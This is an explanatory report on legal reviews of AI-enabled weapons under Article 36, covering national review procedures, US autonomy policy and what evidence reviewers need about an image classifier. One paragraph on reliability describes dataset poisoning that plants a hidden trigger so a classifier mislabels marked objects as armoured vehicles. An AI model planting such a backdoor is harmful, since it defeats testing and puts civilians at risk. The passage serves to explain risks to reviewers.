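# Legal Weapons Reviews of AI-Enabled Systems and the Understanding of Capabilities They Require

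## What a legal weapons review is and why learned models are hard to review

A legal weapons review is a state's assessment of whether using a new weapon or way of fighting would violate international law in some or all circumstances. States conduct it before fielding the weapon. Lawyers, usually working for a ministry of defence, gather evidence about what the weapon does, compare it with the rules that bind their state, and advise whether the armed forces may use the weapon freely, only under conditions, or not at all. The usual legal basis is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949, so the review is also called an Article 36 review. The "vast majority of States" have joined the Protocol, according to *Legal Review of New Weapons*, a factsheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Goussac and Liivoja, in *Legal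 Reviews of Military AI* (July 2026), name the United States and Israel among the states that have not joined but review weapons as national policy.

Every review requires the lawyer to forecast what the weapon will do in conditions that have not arisen yet. In one fictional example, the weapon is a loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Its camera feeds an onboard image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, and the drone dives on whatever the classifier labels an armoured vehicle. Nobody confirms the target after launch, so the drone is an autonomous weapon system, meaning one that selects and engages targets without further human intervention once activated. Forecasting what the warhead will do is routine, but the classifier is much harder to forecast because it is a learned model, and no engineer wrote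 its rule for recognising an armoured vehicle.

### The text of Article 36

The obligation is one sentence long. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare", it must "determine whether its employment would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the Protocol or by any other international law that binds the state. The drafters did not specify who should decide this, by what procedure, or on what evidence.

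They did not define the key terms either. McClelland (2003), who was then reviewing land equipment for the British Army, offers a practitioner's working definitions in *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36*. He describes a "weapon" as having an offensive capability that forces can apply to a military object or an enemy combatant. The ICRC's handbook, *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods* (Lawand, 2006), explains in plain terms that "means" are the tools of war and "methods" are the ways forces use them. McClelland would read "means" and "methods" together to include equipment that is not itself a weapon but contributes directly to a force's offensive capability, such as a mine-clearance vehicle. A communications network might also qualify, and he thinks a reviewer can only decide that by understanding how the network functions and what the military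 does with it. The same question now arises for decision-support systems, software that informs a human's targeting decision without carrying out the attack.

McClelland and Lawand disagree about how much of a weapon's use the review should cover. McClelland leaves out tactics and rules of engagement (the orders that govern when troops may open fire) because these depend on the particular operation, while Lawand includes both. Lawand's wider reading seems to fit the loitering munition better, since its lawfulness may depend on an order such as "launch only over open desert".

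A weapon counts as "new" if it is new to the state buying it, even if another army has used it for twenty years. An upgrade can also make an old weapon new if it changes what the weapon can do.

The reviewer judges only the weapon's "normal or expected use", a phrase Lawand takes from the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, and need not foresee every misuse, since soldiers can misuse almost any weapon. The review therefore does not cover a commander who deliberately sends the munition against a bus depot, but it does cover a munition that dives on a bus during an ordinary mission because the classifier labelled the bus an armoured vehicle.

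### Where the duty came from

The idea of assessing new weapons is older than the Protocol. In the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, a group of states renounced explosive projectiles weighing under 400 grammes and reserved the right to reach a further understanding about "future improvements which science may effect in the armament of troops". According to Lawand, no other treaty addressed the assessment of new weapons until Article 36, although Sweden and the United States had set up formal national reviews by 1974.

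In the meantime, states regulated weapons in two ways, and McClelland finds a gap in each. Restrictions on how forces could use weapons still allowed states to develop new weapons with different capabilities. When states banned particular types, a weapon could be described so that it fell outside the ban. Requiring each state to check the weapons it develops would catch at least some of those that these rules missed.

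Some states wanted more than self-checking. During the drafting of the Protocol, they proposed an international mechanism to assess new weapons, but it attracted too little support, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), an earlier post by Goussac and Liivoja. One plan along these lines came to a vote on 31 May 1977. The *Official Records of the Diplomatic Conference* (1978), published by the Swiss government's Federal Political Department, contain the debate. Mexico and its co-sponsors wanted a standing committee of 31 states to recommend which conventional weapons the world should ban or restrict. The committee would not have ruled on each new design, but it would have given an international body a role in assessing weapons. Mexico's delegate pointed out that there had been more than a hundred armed conflicts since 1945,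 all of them in developing countries. The Soviet Union and France replied that the subject belonged in disarmament talks, and the United Kingdom objected that the committee's criteria ignored military and political considerations. The proposal failed with 59 votes in favour, 32 against and 10 abstentions. It won just under 65 per cent of the votes for and against, and needed two-thirds.

So each state remained the judge of its own weapons, with no obligation to publish its findings. Goussac and Liivoja note that government experts who met before the negotiations had already discussed "the automation of the battlefield". The drafters' generation was therefore aware that machines might take over some of the soldier's role.

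### The rules a reviewer applies

Reviewers start with bans on specific weapons, then turn to more general rules. The banned weapons include poison, chemical and biological weapons, bullets that expand in the body, lasers designed to blind permanently, and weapons that injure mainly by fragments invisible to X-rays. Some of these bans come from treaties and bind only the states that have joined them. Others are also customary law, which arises from what states consistently do and accept as obligatory. No such ban names image classifiers or loitering munitions.

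If no specific ban applies, the reviewer turns to the general rules on weapons. Article 35 of the Protocol prohibits weapons of a nature to cause "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", meaning harm to combatants beyond what the military purpose requires. It also prohibits weapons meant or expected to cause environmental harm that is at once widespread, long-term and severe. Under Article 51(4), a weapon is unlawfully indiscriminate if forces cannot direct it at a specific military objective, or cannot limit its effects as the Protocol requires, so that it strikes soldiers and civilians without distinction. For a weapon that no existing rule covers, the ICRC guide refers reviewers to the Martens clause, an old treaty formula that keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

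Other rules govern each attack. Distinction requires the attacker to distinguish military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to target only military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule on precautions requires the attacker to verify the target, choose means that spare civilians where feasible, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be protected. Commanders apply these rules in the field to the specific situation they face.

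This division of labour works well enough for most weapons, since the lawyer can assess whether a rifle can be aimed and leave the choice of target to the soldier. But the attack rules still have some bearing on a review. Lawand gives the example of a bomb with a very wide destructive radius. A reviewer can foresee that forces will struggle to use it lawfully against targets in a town, and should attach conditions to the approval. The review and the attack rules overlap far more for the loitering munition. After launch, its classifier does a job that would otherwise fall to a soldier, distinguishing an armoured vehicle from a lorry. If the classifier is wrong too often, no later human decision in the same attack will correct it. Reviewers therefore need evidence about distinction at the time of the review, months or years before anyone knows where the attack will take place.

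### Why a shell is easier to forecast than a classifier

Some artillery shells fail to explode, and even well-aimed ones scatter around the target. But the scatter depends on things engineers can measure, such as the shell's mass and shape, the propellant charge, the wind and the air density, and the physics connecting them is the same on every battlefield. Effects also vary smoothly, so engineers can learn a lot about what will happen at eleven kilometres from firings at ten and twelve. The design stays fixed, so trials of one batch are good evidence about the next, which manufacturers sample and test anyway. McClelland describes a 1990s ICRC project on the injuries weapons cause, which started from the premise that some effects depend on design and are "therefore foreseeable". Critics attacked the project on other grounds, chiefly that it failed to weigh military necessity.

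A classifier gets its behaviour differently. A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers recording the brightness and colour of each point. The classifier is usually a neural network, a long sequence of multiplications, additions and other simple operations that turns those numbers into a score for each label, such as "armoured vehicle", "lorry" and "other". The operations use adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them. The weights start out more or less random, so the first scores are worthless.

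Training adjusts the weights. Developers collect pictures that people have already labelled, run each one through the network, and calculate an error, *L*, that is large when the correct label got a low score. Calculus then gives the slope of that error for every weight, that is, how much *L* would rise or fall if the weight changed slightly. The training program moves each weight a small step downhill:

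new weight = old weight − step size × (∂*L*/∂weight)

It repeats this for many thousands of pictures, usually many times each, until the error is low. The developers then typically freeze the weights and install the network in the product.

No one states at any point in this process what an armoured vehicle looks like. The code that a reviewer could read sets out the sequence of operations and the training procedure, and with different weights the same code would sort healthy leaves from diseased ones. The two programs differ only in their weights, which are several million numbers with no labels such as "turret" to show what they represent. Knowing what the network was trained to do does not tell a reviewer which features it uses, because training favours any pattern that lowers the error on the pictures supplied. If most of the armoured vehicles in those pictures stood on sand and most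 of the lorries on tarmac, the colour of the ground would be a useful clue, and the finished network may depend on it.

With frozen weights, the classifier will normally give the same scores for the same picture every time, and anyone who has the weights can calculate those scores exactly. But there is no general statement of how it will score pictures that nobody has run yet. Even a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of possible images has more than 360,000 digits. Nearly all of them are meaningless noise, but the ones that could plausibly come up over a battlefield still far outnumber any set of trials. Pictures also can't be ordered along a single scale, as firing distances can, so success on two pictures doesn't guarantee success on a third that seems to lie between them.

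There are three ways to learn more about such a model. Behavioural evaluation means measuring how the model responds to inputs in trials, simulations or exercises. Interpretability means examining the model's internal computation to find out which features of a picture lead to which score. Developmental analysis means studying the model's training data, its training process and how its abilities changed during training.

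### Four features that limit reviews of military AI

Goussac and Liivoja, both specialists in weapons law, argue that legal reviews of military AI are essential but insufficient. They argue, in part, that four features of the technology make the older review method harder to apply. They reason from how AI works and how militaries buy it. They do not count reviews that went wrong, and an outsider could hardly do so, because states disclose so little about their reviews.

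Breadth is first on their list. AI is a set of techniques that militaries apply to many functions, from intelligence to command and control, so more areas of law can be relevant. Human rights law may matter if forces use a system outside armed conflict, and the law on the use of force may matter if the system informs a decision about self-defence. Since lawfulness often depends more on the circumstances of use than on the design, they want reviews to identify the conditions for lawful use, not just whether a system is permitted or prohibited. The loitering munition is an easy case because it is clearly a weapon. For software that is harder to classify as a weapon, they point to Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, under which states undertake to respect the Conventions and ensure respect for them. Its wording is not limited to weapons or to the period before use.

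Iterative development is a bigger problem for the munition. A review at a fixed point assumes that the weapon in service is the one the lawyers examined, but developers keep retraining and updating AI products, and increasingly supply them as a service. If the manufacturer retrains the classifier on winter scenes, every weight may change while the airframe, warhead and code stay the same. McClelland's question about upgrades is whether the change affects the weapon's capability. Reviewers can easily answer that for a lighter casing, but they need new evidence to answer it for retrained weights.

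Reliability bears most directly on the forecast. Goussac and Liivoja describe AI capabilities as potentially opaque, brittle and open to tampering. People cannot readily inspect how an opaque system reaches its outputs, and a brittle system may perform worse when operating conditions differ from those in its training data. Their example of tampering is a manipulated dataset that causes a model to misclassify targets in ways that tests under normal conditions would not reveal. For instance, an adversary might add pictures that tie a certain painted mark to the label "armoured vehicle", and trials without the mark would not detect the problem.

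Their 2025 post asks for "a full understanding of the relevant capability" before a review. Taken literally, that standard might also disqualify some older weapons, and Lawand's test of "foreseeable effects" is more realistic. The post also concedes that militaries have run software for decades without serious worries about its legality. That is a reasonable objection to treating AI as a special case, but it is weaker for learned models, because conventional software follows rules that one programmer wrote and another can check.

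The last feature is the role of industry. The companies that build these systems hold much of the test data and expertise that a review needs, and trade secrets, fear of liability, classification and a shortage of technical skill among reviewers can all keep that knowledge from the state. Under the ICRC's guide, a state that buys a weapon must still conduct its own review and cannot simply rely on the opinion of the vendor or another government. A ministry that buys the loitering munition off the shelf would therefore be responsible for a classifier whose training images it may never have seen.

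## How states conduct reviews

Article 36 sets no procedure, so states have devised their own. The campaign group Article 36 (2016), named after the provision, has pointed out that no international body oversees these procedures and that there are no agreed standards. Outsiders know mostly what defence ministries choose to describe. Two researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), compiled the most useful collection of these descriptions, the *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews*. They sent governments a questionnaire and wrote up the answers from nine countries. Because governments were describing their own procedures, the answers show how a review is supposed to go, which may differ from what happens in practice. The Dutch answer is detailed enough to follow a review from request to decision.

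### A Dutch review from start to finish

Suppose the Royal Netherlands Army wants to buy the loitering munition. The review starts when the army's procurement or planning staff send a request, by email or internal memo, to the secretary of the Advisory Commission on International Law and Conventional Weapons Use. The Dutch defence minister set up this commission in 1978. It reviews any instrument intended to cause harm or damage, however slight, so the munition qualifies. The army can ask for a faster review if it can show why it needs the weapon urgently.

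A working group chaired by the ministry's deputy director of legal affairs carries out the investigation. The other members come from the policy, planning and equipment branches, the medical service, the navy, army and air force, and the military police. They can invite outside experts. The group decides by consensus, so neither the chair nor a majority can override a member's objection.

The file begins with the manufacturer's technical specifications. How far the group trusts them depends on the type of weapon and its past dealings with the company, but it at least checks them against open sources. If it wants more information, it can ask the army to run tests, tell the manufacturer which tests to run, or bring in a scientific institute. It never accepts a manufacturer's assurance that a weapon is lawful. It may give weight to another government's assessment if that government will explain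 its reasoning or has a good record of making such assessments.

Under German rules, reviewers normally receive a complete technical description of the weapon's intended use, actual effects, reliability and remaining risks, along with an account of its environmental effects and, where relevant, a medical opinion. Dutch reviewers do not usually treat reliability as part of the legal review, although they can consider the data if someone supplies it. The ministry leaves reliability to procurement staff, who have reason to care about it because Dutch soldiers' safety depends on it and the budget is tight.

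That arrangement makes sense for a rifle that jams but suits the loitering munition badly, because a classifier that labels one bus in fifty as an armoured vehicle is both unreliable and bad at distinguishing civilian objects from military targets. Procurement staff who are thinking about cost and their own troops might accept an error rate that a lawyer would not. The Dutch reviewers examine any concerns about a weapon's targeting, so they might catch the problem, but they would need the reliability data to do so.

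Once the file is complete, the group turns to the legal questions, which states seem to take in much the same order. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, describes the usual sequence: whether Article 36 applies, whether a specific rule bans or restricts the weapon, and, if none does, whether a general rule does. Article 36 clearly applies to the munition, and a specific ban is unlikely to cover it unless the warhead is unusual. Among the general rules, the one on unnecessary suffering should raise no issues beyond those raised by existing anti-tank weapons. The rule against indiscriminate weapons is harder to apply because the answer depends on the classifier.

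Lawyers disagree about whether the Martens clause, which appeals to humanity and public conscience, forms a separate step in a weapons review. *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* (Boulanin, 2015) includes it as a final test. Buchan thinks state practice does not support a free-standing test and would use the clause only to help interpret other rules. The choice could decide whether some autonomous weapons pass review. A reviewer who applied "the dictates of public conscience" directly might reject a system, however accurate, because no human chooses each target.

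The Dutch process also considers policy, environmental concerns and possible bad publicity. The working group then sends a draft opinion to the commission, which the Chief of Defence chairs, and the commission sends its approved opinion to the minister. The minister can approve a weapon, approve it with conditions, or reject it, and the decision binds the armed forces. By 2017 the Netherlands had approved very few weapons or ammunition types without conditions. Troops receive these conditions in operating instructions or directives, which might, for example, allow them to launch a munition only over open desert.

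When reviewers expect to reject a weapon, they tell the army early, so that it can withdraw the request or propose a different product. The number of formal rejections therefore probably understates how often reviews stop a purchase.

### How national procedures differ

Some reviewing bodies have much more independence and authority than others. Sweden's delegation is separate from the government and handles two or three reviews a year. Its decisions are advisory, and agencies can appeal them to the government. Belgium's commission has six permanent members, including a military doctor. It normally needs unanimity, and when its members cannot agree, it sends their differing opinions to the Chief of Defence. In Germany, a steering group's legal assessment binds the ministry unless someone overrules it.

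In Britain, military lawyers from the three services write the advice. The experts they consulted must confirm the facts before the lawyers sign, and another lawyer then checks the work. The experts' confirmation would be useful for a machine-learning model, since a lawyer could easily misread a table of test results. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK weapon reviews* (2016) commits Britain to doing its own review of a weapon bought from an ally, even if the ally has already done one.

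States also begin reviews at different stages. Norway aims to begin in the concept or study phase, while Swiss lawyers join when officials draft the specifications and must confirm legality before the final purchase. Timing probably matters more for a classifier than for a shell, because a lawyer who joins early can ask for the contract to require particular training images and trials, rather than having to rely on whatever data the manufacturer collected.

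The table compares nine states. The Australian entries come from a Department of Defence instruction and from an account by Damian Copeland, a colonel and lawyer in the Australian Defence Force, in the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024). The other entries draw mainly on Boulanin and Verbruggen and describe practice in 2017, so some procedures may have changed.

| State | Who reviews | When | What the review covers | Provision for autonomy or AI |
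|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Lawyers in each military department | No single stage set across the department | Weapons and weapon systems; new methods only where appropriate | Separate policy review under Directive 3000.09 |
| United Kingdom | Military lawyers at a defence ministry centre | Varies; can last as long as development | New weapons, means and methods, and weapons modified for a different use; not nuclear weapons | None described |
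| Australia | Defence legal officers | Legal advice at formal decision gates; review before service | New or materially modified weapons, means and methods | Extra "functional" analysis in the revised guide |
| Netherlands | Working group and commission; minister decides | On request from the service that wants the weapon | Any instrument intended to cause harm; methods rarely | 2017 paper with Switzerland counts targeting sensors as part of a weapon system |
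| Switzerland | Law of Armed Conflict Section of the defence ministry | From drafting specifications to final purchase | New weapons, changes to performance or intended use, and methods | Same 2017 paper |
| Sweden | Independent delegation | On request, preferably early | Weapons for the forces, coast guard and police; means and methods | None described |
| Norway | Chief of Defence, with an advisory committee for difficult cases | Concept or study phase | Weapons, means and methods | None specific, but systems that support operational planning need a legal assessment |
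| Belgium | Commission advising the Chief of Defence | Notification as early as possible | Weapons, means and methods | None described |
| Germany | Steering group in the defence ministry | Earliest possible stage, sometimes in phases | Conventional weapons, means and methods | None described |

Most of these procedures had no special step for AI in 2017. France, which is not in the table, proposed in 2020 that states exchange information on their procedures and define best practices together. The United States and Australia have gone further than most in addressing autonomy. The United States added a policy review alongside the legal one, and Australia has been changing the legal review itself.

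### The United States and Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon leaves each military department to regulate its own legal reviews. Lawyers ask three main questions: whether the weapon's intended use is calculated to cause superfluous injury, whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited class. If the weapon passes, they look for legal restrictions specific to its type. A reviewing lawyer usually cannot impose conditions alone but can recommend training or rules of engagement. According to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, Army soldiers who substantially change a fielded weapon's intended use or expected effects invalidate the original legal opinion, and a central legal office must then review the weapon again.

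The U.S. Department of Defense has a separate policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09. Under the original 2012 version, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen, three of the department's most senior officials had to approve certain autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. In January 2023, the department replaced that version with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the new version requires testing of both software and hardware, and training that helps commanders and operators understand the system's "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" in realistic conditions. Buyers of the loitering munition would therefore have to learn a good deal about the classifier to comply with the policy, even if the legal review did not require it.

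This policy is now under revision. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the secretary about the risks, requesting details of safeguards if the new version speeds up fielding, compresses testing or limits commanders' ability to exercise judgement over force (Gallego, 2026). DefenseScoop made the letter public in *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The same month Senators Coons and Reed proposed the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would write review and verification requirements for autonomous weapons and AI into statute, where a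 memorandum alone could not remove them (Coons and Reed, 2026).

The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September 2026, but the Pentagon had apparently not published a new text by early December. A revision would not by itself end the legal reviews, which are based on a separate acquisition directive, but it could weaken them because the lawyers rely on evidence from the same test programmes. If officials cut a classifier's trials from six months to six weeks, for example, the lawyer would have less evidence for answering the same legal question.

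### How many states review, and whether non-parties must

Scholars still put the number of states known to conduct reviews at "fewer than 20", a figure from a 2019 article by Patrick Griffiths in The Strategist, an Australian commentary site. Buchan relies on it in 2026, which suggests that nobody has produced a better count. More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, so even if every reviewing state were a party, fewer than 12 per cent of the parties would be known to comply.

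That percentage is a rough guide at best, because Article 36 does not require a standing committee. A state could comply by having one qualified official examine each purchase, without telling anyone. But Boulanin also concluded in 2015 that the "vast majority" of states had no review procedure, and it seems unlikely that well over a hundred states are doing careful reviews in private.

It is also disputed whether a state outside the Protocol has any duty to review. It could have one under customary law, but Buchan explains why that is hard to establish. When nearly every state has joined a treaty, there is little practice outside it, and the parties may be acting only because the treaty binds them. Lawyers call this the Baxter paradox. International courts have sometimes overcome this problem by treating very wide membership of a treaty as evidence of custom, and the argument is stronger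 when successive treaties contain the same rule. Supporters of a customary duty to review can point to the Protocol's membership and to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868.

The argument has serious weaknesses. Most parties to the Protocol apparently do not conduct the reviews, so there is little evidence of consistent practice. The declaration is also a doubtful precedent, because the states that made it did not clearly promise that each would assess its own weapons.

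The practice of non-parties carries particular weight, and the United States and Israel are the only ones known to conduct reviews. The United States has told a UN group of government experts that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel told a UN meeting in April 2016 that legal reviews are "the best instrument" for ensuring that a state uses only lawful means of warfare, but it did not call the duty customary. The claim that Article 36 as a whole is customary law looks weak on this evidence.

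A better argument for a duty to review new weapons rests on Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, in which states promise to ensure respect for the Conventions. The ICRC said in 2019 that the duty follows from this promise. Boulanin notes that the ICRC's 2006 guide had already suggested that the duty arguably applies to every state. Buchan agrees that a state cannot ensure respect for international humanitarian law, the rules on how wars are fought, if it fields weapons without checking them. But the duty Buchan derives is narrower than the one in Article 36. It applies before fielding, whereas Article 36 applies once a state begins to study a weapon. It also covers only international humanitarian law, not human rights law or other obligations.

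Common Article 1 prescribes no procedure, so a state could argue that it complies by checking each attack instead of reviewing the weapon. For a rifle, that might be enough. But a legal adviser deciding whether to launch a loitering munition needs to know how often its classifier mistakes lorries for armoured vehicles. Nobody can find that out on the morning of an attack, so someone must have studied the weapon beforehand, whatever the state calls that study. The United States checks both weapons and attacks. *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, quotes a US statement that describes one legal review when a weapon is new and another for each specific operation that uses it.

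The dispute makes little immediate difference to the United States or Israel, because both review weapons anyway. It matters more for other states that have not joined the Protocol, such as Turkey, where the company STM makes the Kargu-2, an autonomous drone. According to the Lieber Institute post, a UN panel reported in 2021 that forces aligned with one of Libya's rival governments had used the drone against supply convoys.

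### Which AI systems need a review

A review clearly covers software that forms part of a weapon. In their 2017 paper, the Netherlands and Switzerland said that a reviewer of a missile system must consider its installed targeting sensor. Buchan infers from this that a component belongs to a weapon system if it is an "integral element" of it. The loitering munition's classifier easily meets that test, since the drone cannot choose a target without it.

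Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets and mortar shells, detects an incoming projectile, predicts whether it will hit a populated area, works out when an interception would be safe given the falling debris, decides whether to fire, and adjusts the interceptor's flight. Buchan would treat all of this as one weapon system because its functions form an unbroken chain from identifying the target to engaging it. A reviewer would therefore have to examine the interceptor, its warhead, and the software that predicts where a rocket will land. Iron Dome's defensive purpose does not exempt it, because the Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence "whether in offence or in defence".

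Lavender and Gospel are harder to classify because people review their output before any weapon is used. Both combine and cross-check large amounts of data to propose targets. According to Buchan, who relies on press reports, Israel used Lavender during its war with Hamas to mark people as suspected members of armed groups, and Gospel to identify buildings and other structures. Human analysts vetted the proposals, and more senior intelligence officers made the final decisions. Both programs are therefore decision-support systems, and neither injures anyone directly.

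Buchan still classes them as means of warfare because they directly affect a force's offensive capability, which is McClelland's test. Boulanin had already applied the same reasoning to surveillance systems, arguing that they need a review if they collect and process information used in targeting. Buchan does not class navigation aids on warships or military aircraft as means of warfare, nor software that maps the battlefield.

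A better reason for that line than the word "direct" is that Gospel's output helps decide what to attack, which is the decision that the law of distinction governs. An aid that guides a bomber to its target through fog might add as much to offensive capability as a list of buildings does. If the test is whether a system helps decide what to attack, the same navigation software could need a review when it supplies the coordinates that a missile will strike, where an error of 200 metres could put the missile into a school, but not when it only keeps a supply ship off the rocks. Mapping software raises the same problem, because a map that wrongly shows a building as empty could distort a commander's estimate of civilian harm. Buchan accepts that the answer depends on how equipment works and what role it performs, so this test may refine Buchan's view rather than contradict it.

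Whether a program requires legal review can depend on national definitions. The Pentagon's policy requires reviews of weapons and weapon systems, with no separate category for means of warfare. The Army's 1979 regulation also limits a weapon system to components with a "direct injuring or damaging effect". Gospel has no such effect, so it probably would not require review under that wording. Germany, by contrast, covers objects that directly influence offensive or defensive capabilities, and Norway requires a legal assessment of systems that support operational planning. Both states would have a much stronger basis for reviewing Gospel.

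American commentators are now also arguing over the definitions. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the AI-enabled "kill chain", the software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike, as a weapon system itself. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for a more modest update to the directive's existing categories. The CSIS proposal would apply the rules on autonomous weapons to far more software, but it might also require reviews of many ordinary data tools.

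A broad definition of a weapon helps only if the software reaches the reviewers. In the Netherlands and Sweden, a review starts with a request from the agency that wants the weapon. In Belgium, programme managers must notify the ministry's legal director, who can decide that a product falls outside the definition. These procedures work for a missile, which everyone recognises as a weapon, but an intelligence unit that buys a data-analysis subscription may never think to request a review.

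### Copeland's functional approach

Sanders and Copeland, two specialists in weapons law, argued in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020) that the traditional review, which leaves the rules on particular attacks to commanders, is not enough for autonomous weapons. Copeland explained in 2024 that, without a new ban, the main legal risk in an autonomous weapon comes from how it behaves in use, because the machine performs some of the tasks that the targeting rules govern. The review must therefore test whether the weapon can perform those tasks lawfully.

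Copeland proposes a "functional review" that states could add before or after the traditional steps. For the loitering munition, the reviewer would start with the function of recognising armoured vehicles and the rule of distinction that governs it, then decide how well the munition must perform that function to comply with the law. The reviewer would then list the places and situations in which the army expects to use the munition, obtain performance data for each, and assess the legal risks. Since the data must reflect realistic conditions, the trials would vary the terrain, the weather and the tactical situation. The reviewer would also decide how much human control the munition needs, confirm who is responsible for its use, and identify any problems of reliability, predictability or explainability that add to the legal risk. The reviewer might conclude that the munition is lawful over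 open desert but unlawful near a town.

The Pentagon takes a narrower view. According to its answers in the Boulanin and Verbruggen compendium, targeting issues are "generally not determinative of the lawfulness of a weapon", because it may be possible to judge an attack only when the facts of the operation are known. A weapon fails on targeting grounds only if it is inherently indiscriminate, so one that works well in a single setting, such as an empty desert, might pass. Germany looks for more: a sufficiently broad range of realistic operations in which forces could use the weapon lawfully.

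Buchan's position is closer to Copeland's than to the Pentagon's. Buchan thinks commanders are usually the best judges of distinction, proportionality and precautions, but that reviewers should check whether a weapon makes those rules harder to follow. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes civilians from combatants accurately at low speed on stable ground in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. In that case, Buchan would have the reviewer pass those limits on to commanders as conditions of use. Copeland would want the same information and would make gathering it a standing part of the review.

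For parties to the Protocol, the text supports Copeland's position, because Article 36 requires them to review a weapon against the whole Protocol, including the targeting rules. The Pentagon's objection still has some force for proportionality, since no reviewer can know in advance how valuable a particular target will be. But the functional review covers only the tasks that the machine performs. The munition recognises vehicles but does not weigh civilian harm against military advantage, so the commander must do that before launch. A reviewer can still ask whether the commander will have enough information to do so, such as how far the drone may fly before it picks a target.

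Deciding how well a system must perform is harder. The Protocol sets no maximum rate of misidentification, and Copeland leaves each state to identify the standard. One reviewer might require the classifier to do at least as well as a trained soldier with the same view, while another might require fewer mistakes because the drone cannot get a second opinion. Two careful states could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same munition from the same test results.

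Australia adopted the approach in its revised April 2024 guide to legal reviews. The guide keeps the traditional steps and adds a part, based on the functional review, on new technology. It also extends the review of autonomous weapons throughout their service life. Buchan considers this more than Article 36 requires unless the weapon materially changes. Copeland wrote in March 2024 that the Australian Defence Force would try out the functional step over the following 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in March 2026.

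## What a reviewer must know about a weapon's effects

Every legal test in a weapons review depends on physical facts. A lawyer can't say whether a mine is indiscriminate without knowing how long it stays live, or whether a bullet causes unnecessary suffering without knowing what it does to a body. Since 2006, the ICRC's guide has listed the main facts to establish. Governments are still arguing over what to add for autonomous weapons, and at a UN meeting in Geneva in September 2026 they disagreed over four adjectives.

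### The evidence in the ICRC guide

Lawand sorts the evidence into four groups: technical description, technical performance, health effects and environmental effects. For each of the main legal tests, the table lists the factual questions it depends on and what a file on the loitering munition might contain.

| Legal test | Questions of fact | Evidence for the munition |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on specific weapons | What is the weapon made of, and how does it injure or destroy? | Design drawings; materials in the warhead |
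| Superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering | How large are the wounds, how many victims are likely to die, and does the design cause a particular disability? | Medical data on similar anti-tank warheads |
| Weapons that forces cannot direct at a specific military objective | How accurate and reliable is the targeting mechanism? | Guidance trials; the classifier's error rates |
| Weapons whose effects forces cannot limit | What area does the weapon cover, and can forces confine its effects in space and time? | Blast and fragment radius; limits on flight; what the drone does if it finds no target |
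| Widespread, long-term and severe environmental damage | What damage is likely, how long will it last, and can anyone reverse it? | Contents of the explosive and battery |

Most of this file would be routine because the munition's warhead injures in familiar ways. The reviewer would still have to weigh the injuries against the weapon's military purpose, which means knowing what the army wants it for. Lawand asks for much more about weapons that injure in unfamiliar ways, including whether scientists have gathered all the relevant evidence, whether victims will die on the battlefield or later in hospital, and whether a reasonably equipped medical facility could treat them. A state buying a new kind of energy weapon would therefore have a lot of work to do.

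The classifier's performance is part of the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism. Lawand's examples, failure rates and the sensitivity of unexploded ordnance, suit a fuse better than a neural network. For a guided missile, engineers can express accuracy as the distance between the point of aim and the point of impact. That figure could be excellent for the loitering munition and still mislead a lawyer, because the drone might hit the exact centre of a bus it had misidentified as an armoured vehicle. The file therefore needs separate figures for how accurately the drone flies and how accurately it recognises vehicles.

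Lawand also asks how much a weapon endangers civilians after it has served its military purpose. This question comes from experience with mines and unexploded bombs, but it also applies to a drone that circles for its full flight time and finds no target. The reviewer should know whether the drone will fly home, destroy itself in the air, or come down in a field with a live warhead.

### Why "normal or expected use" requires foresight

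A review of "normal or expected use" can leave out deliberate misuse, but the reviewer still has to foresee where and against what troops will use the weapon, and what it will do there. Lawand connects these two forecasts by pointing out that a weapon's effects result from both its design and how it is used, so a weapon may pass a review for one use and fail for another.

Wishful thinking can distort the forecast of how troops will use a weapon. Suppose the staff buying the munition describe it as a desert weapon, but the army's war plans call for using it over farmland dotted with villages. A reviewer who accepts the description will assess a use the army doesn't plan. The reviewer could check the description against the army's doctrine, rules of engagement and operating procedures, which Lawand would include in the review anyway.

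A reviewer's forecast of a weapon's effects does not have to be exact or predict each individual error. Gunners rely on a shell's known scatter. For an AI target classifier, the equivalent would be knowing how often it mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones, in what circumstances, and with what consequences.

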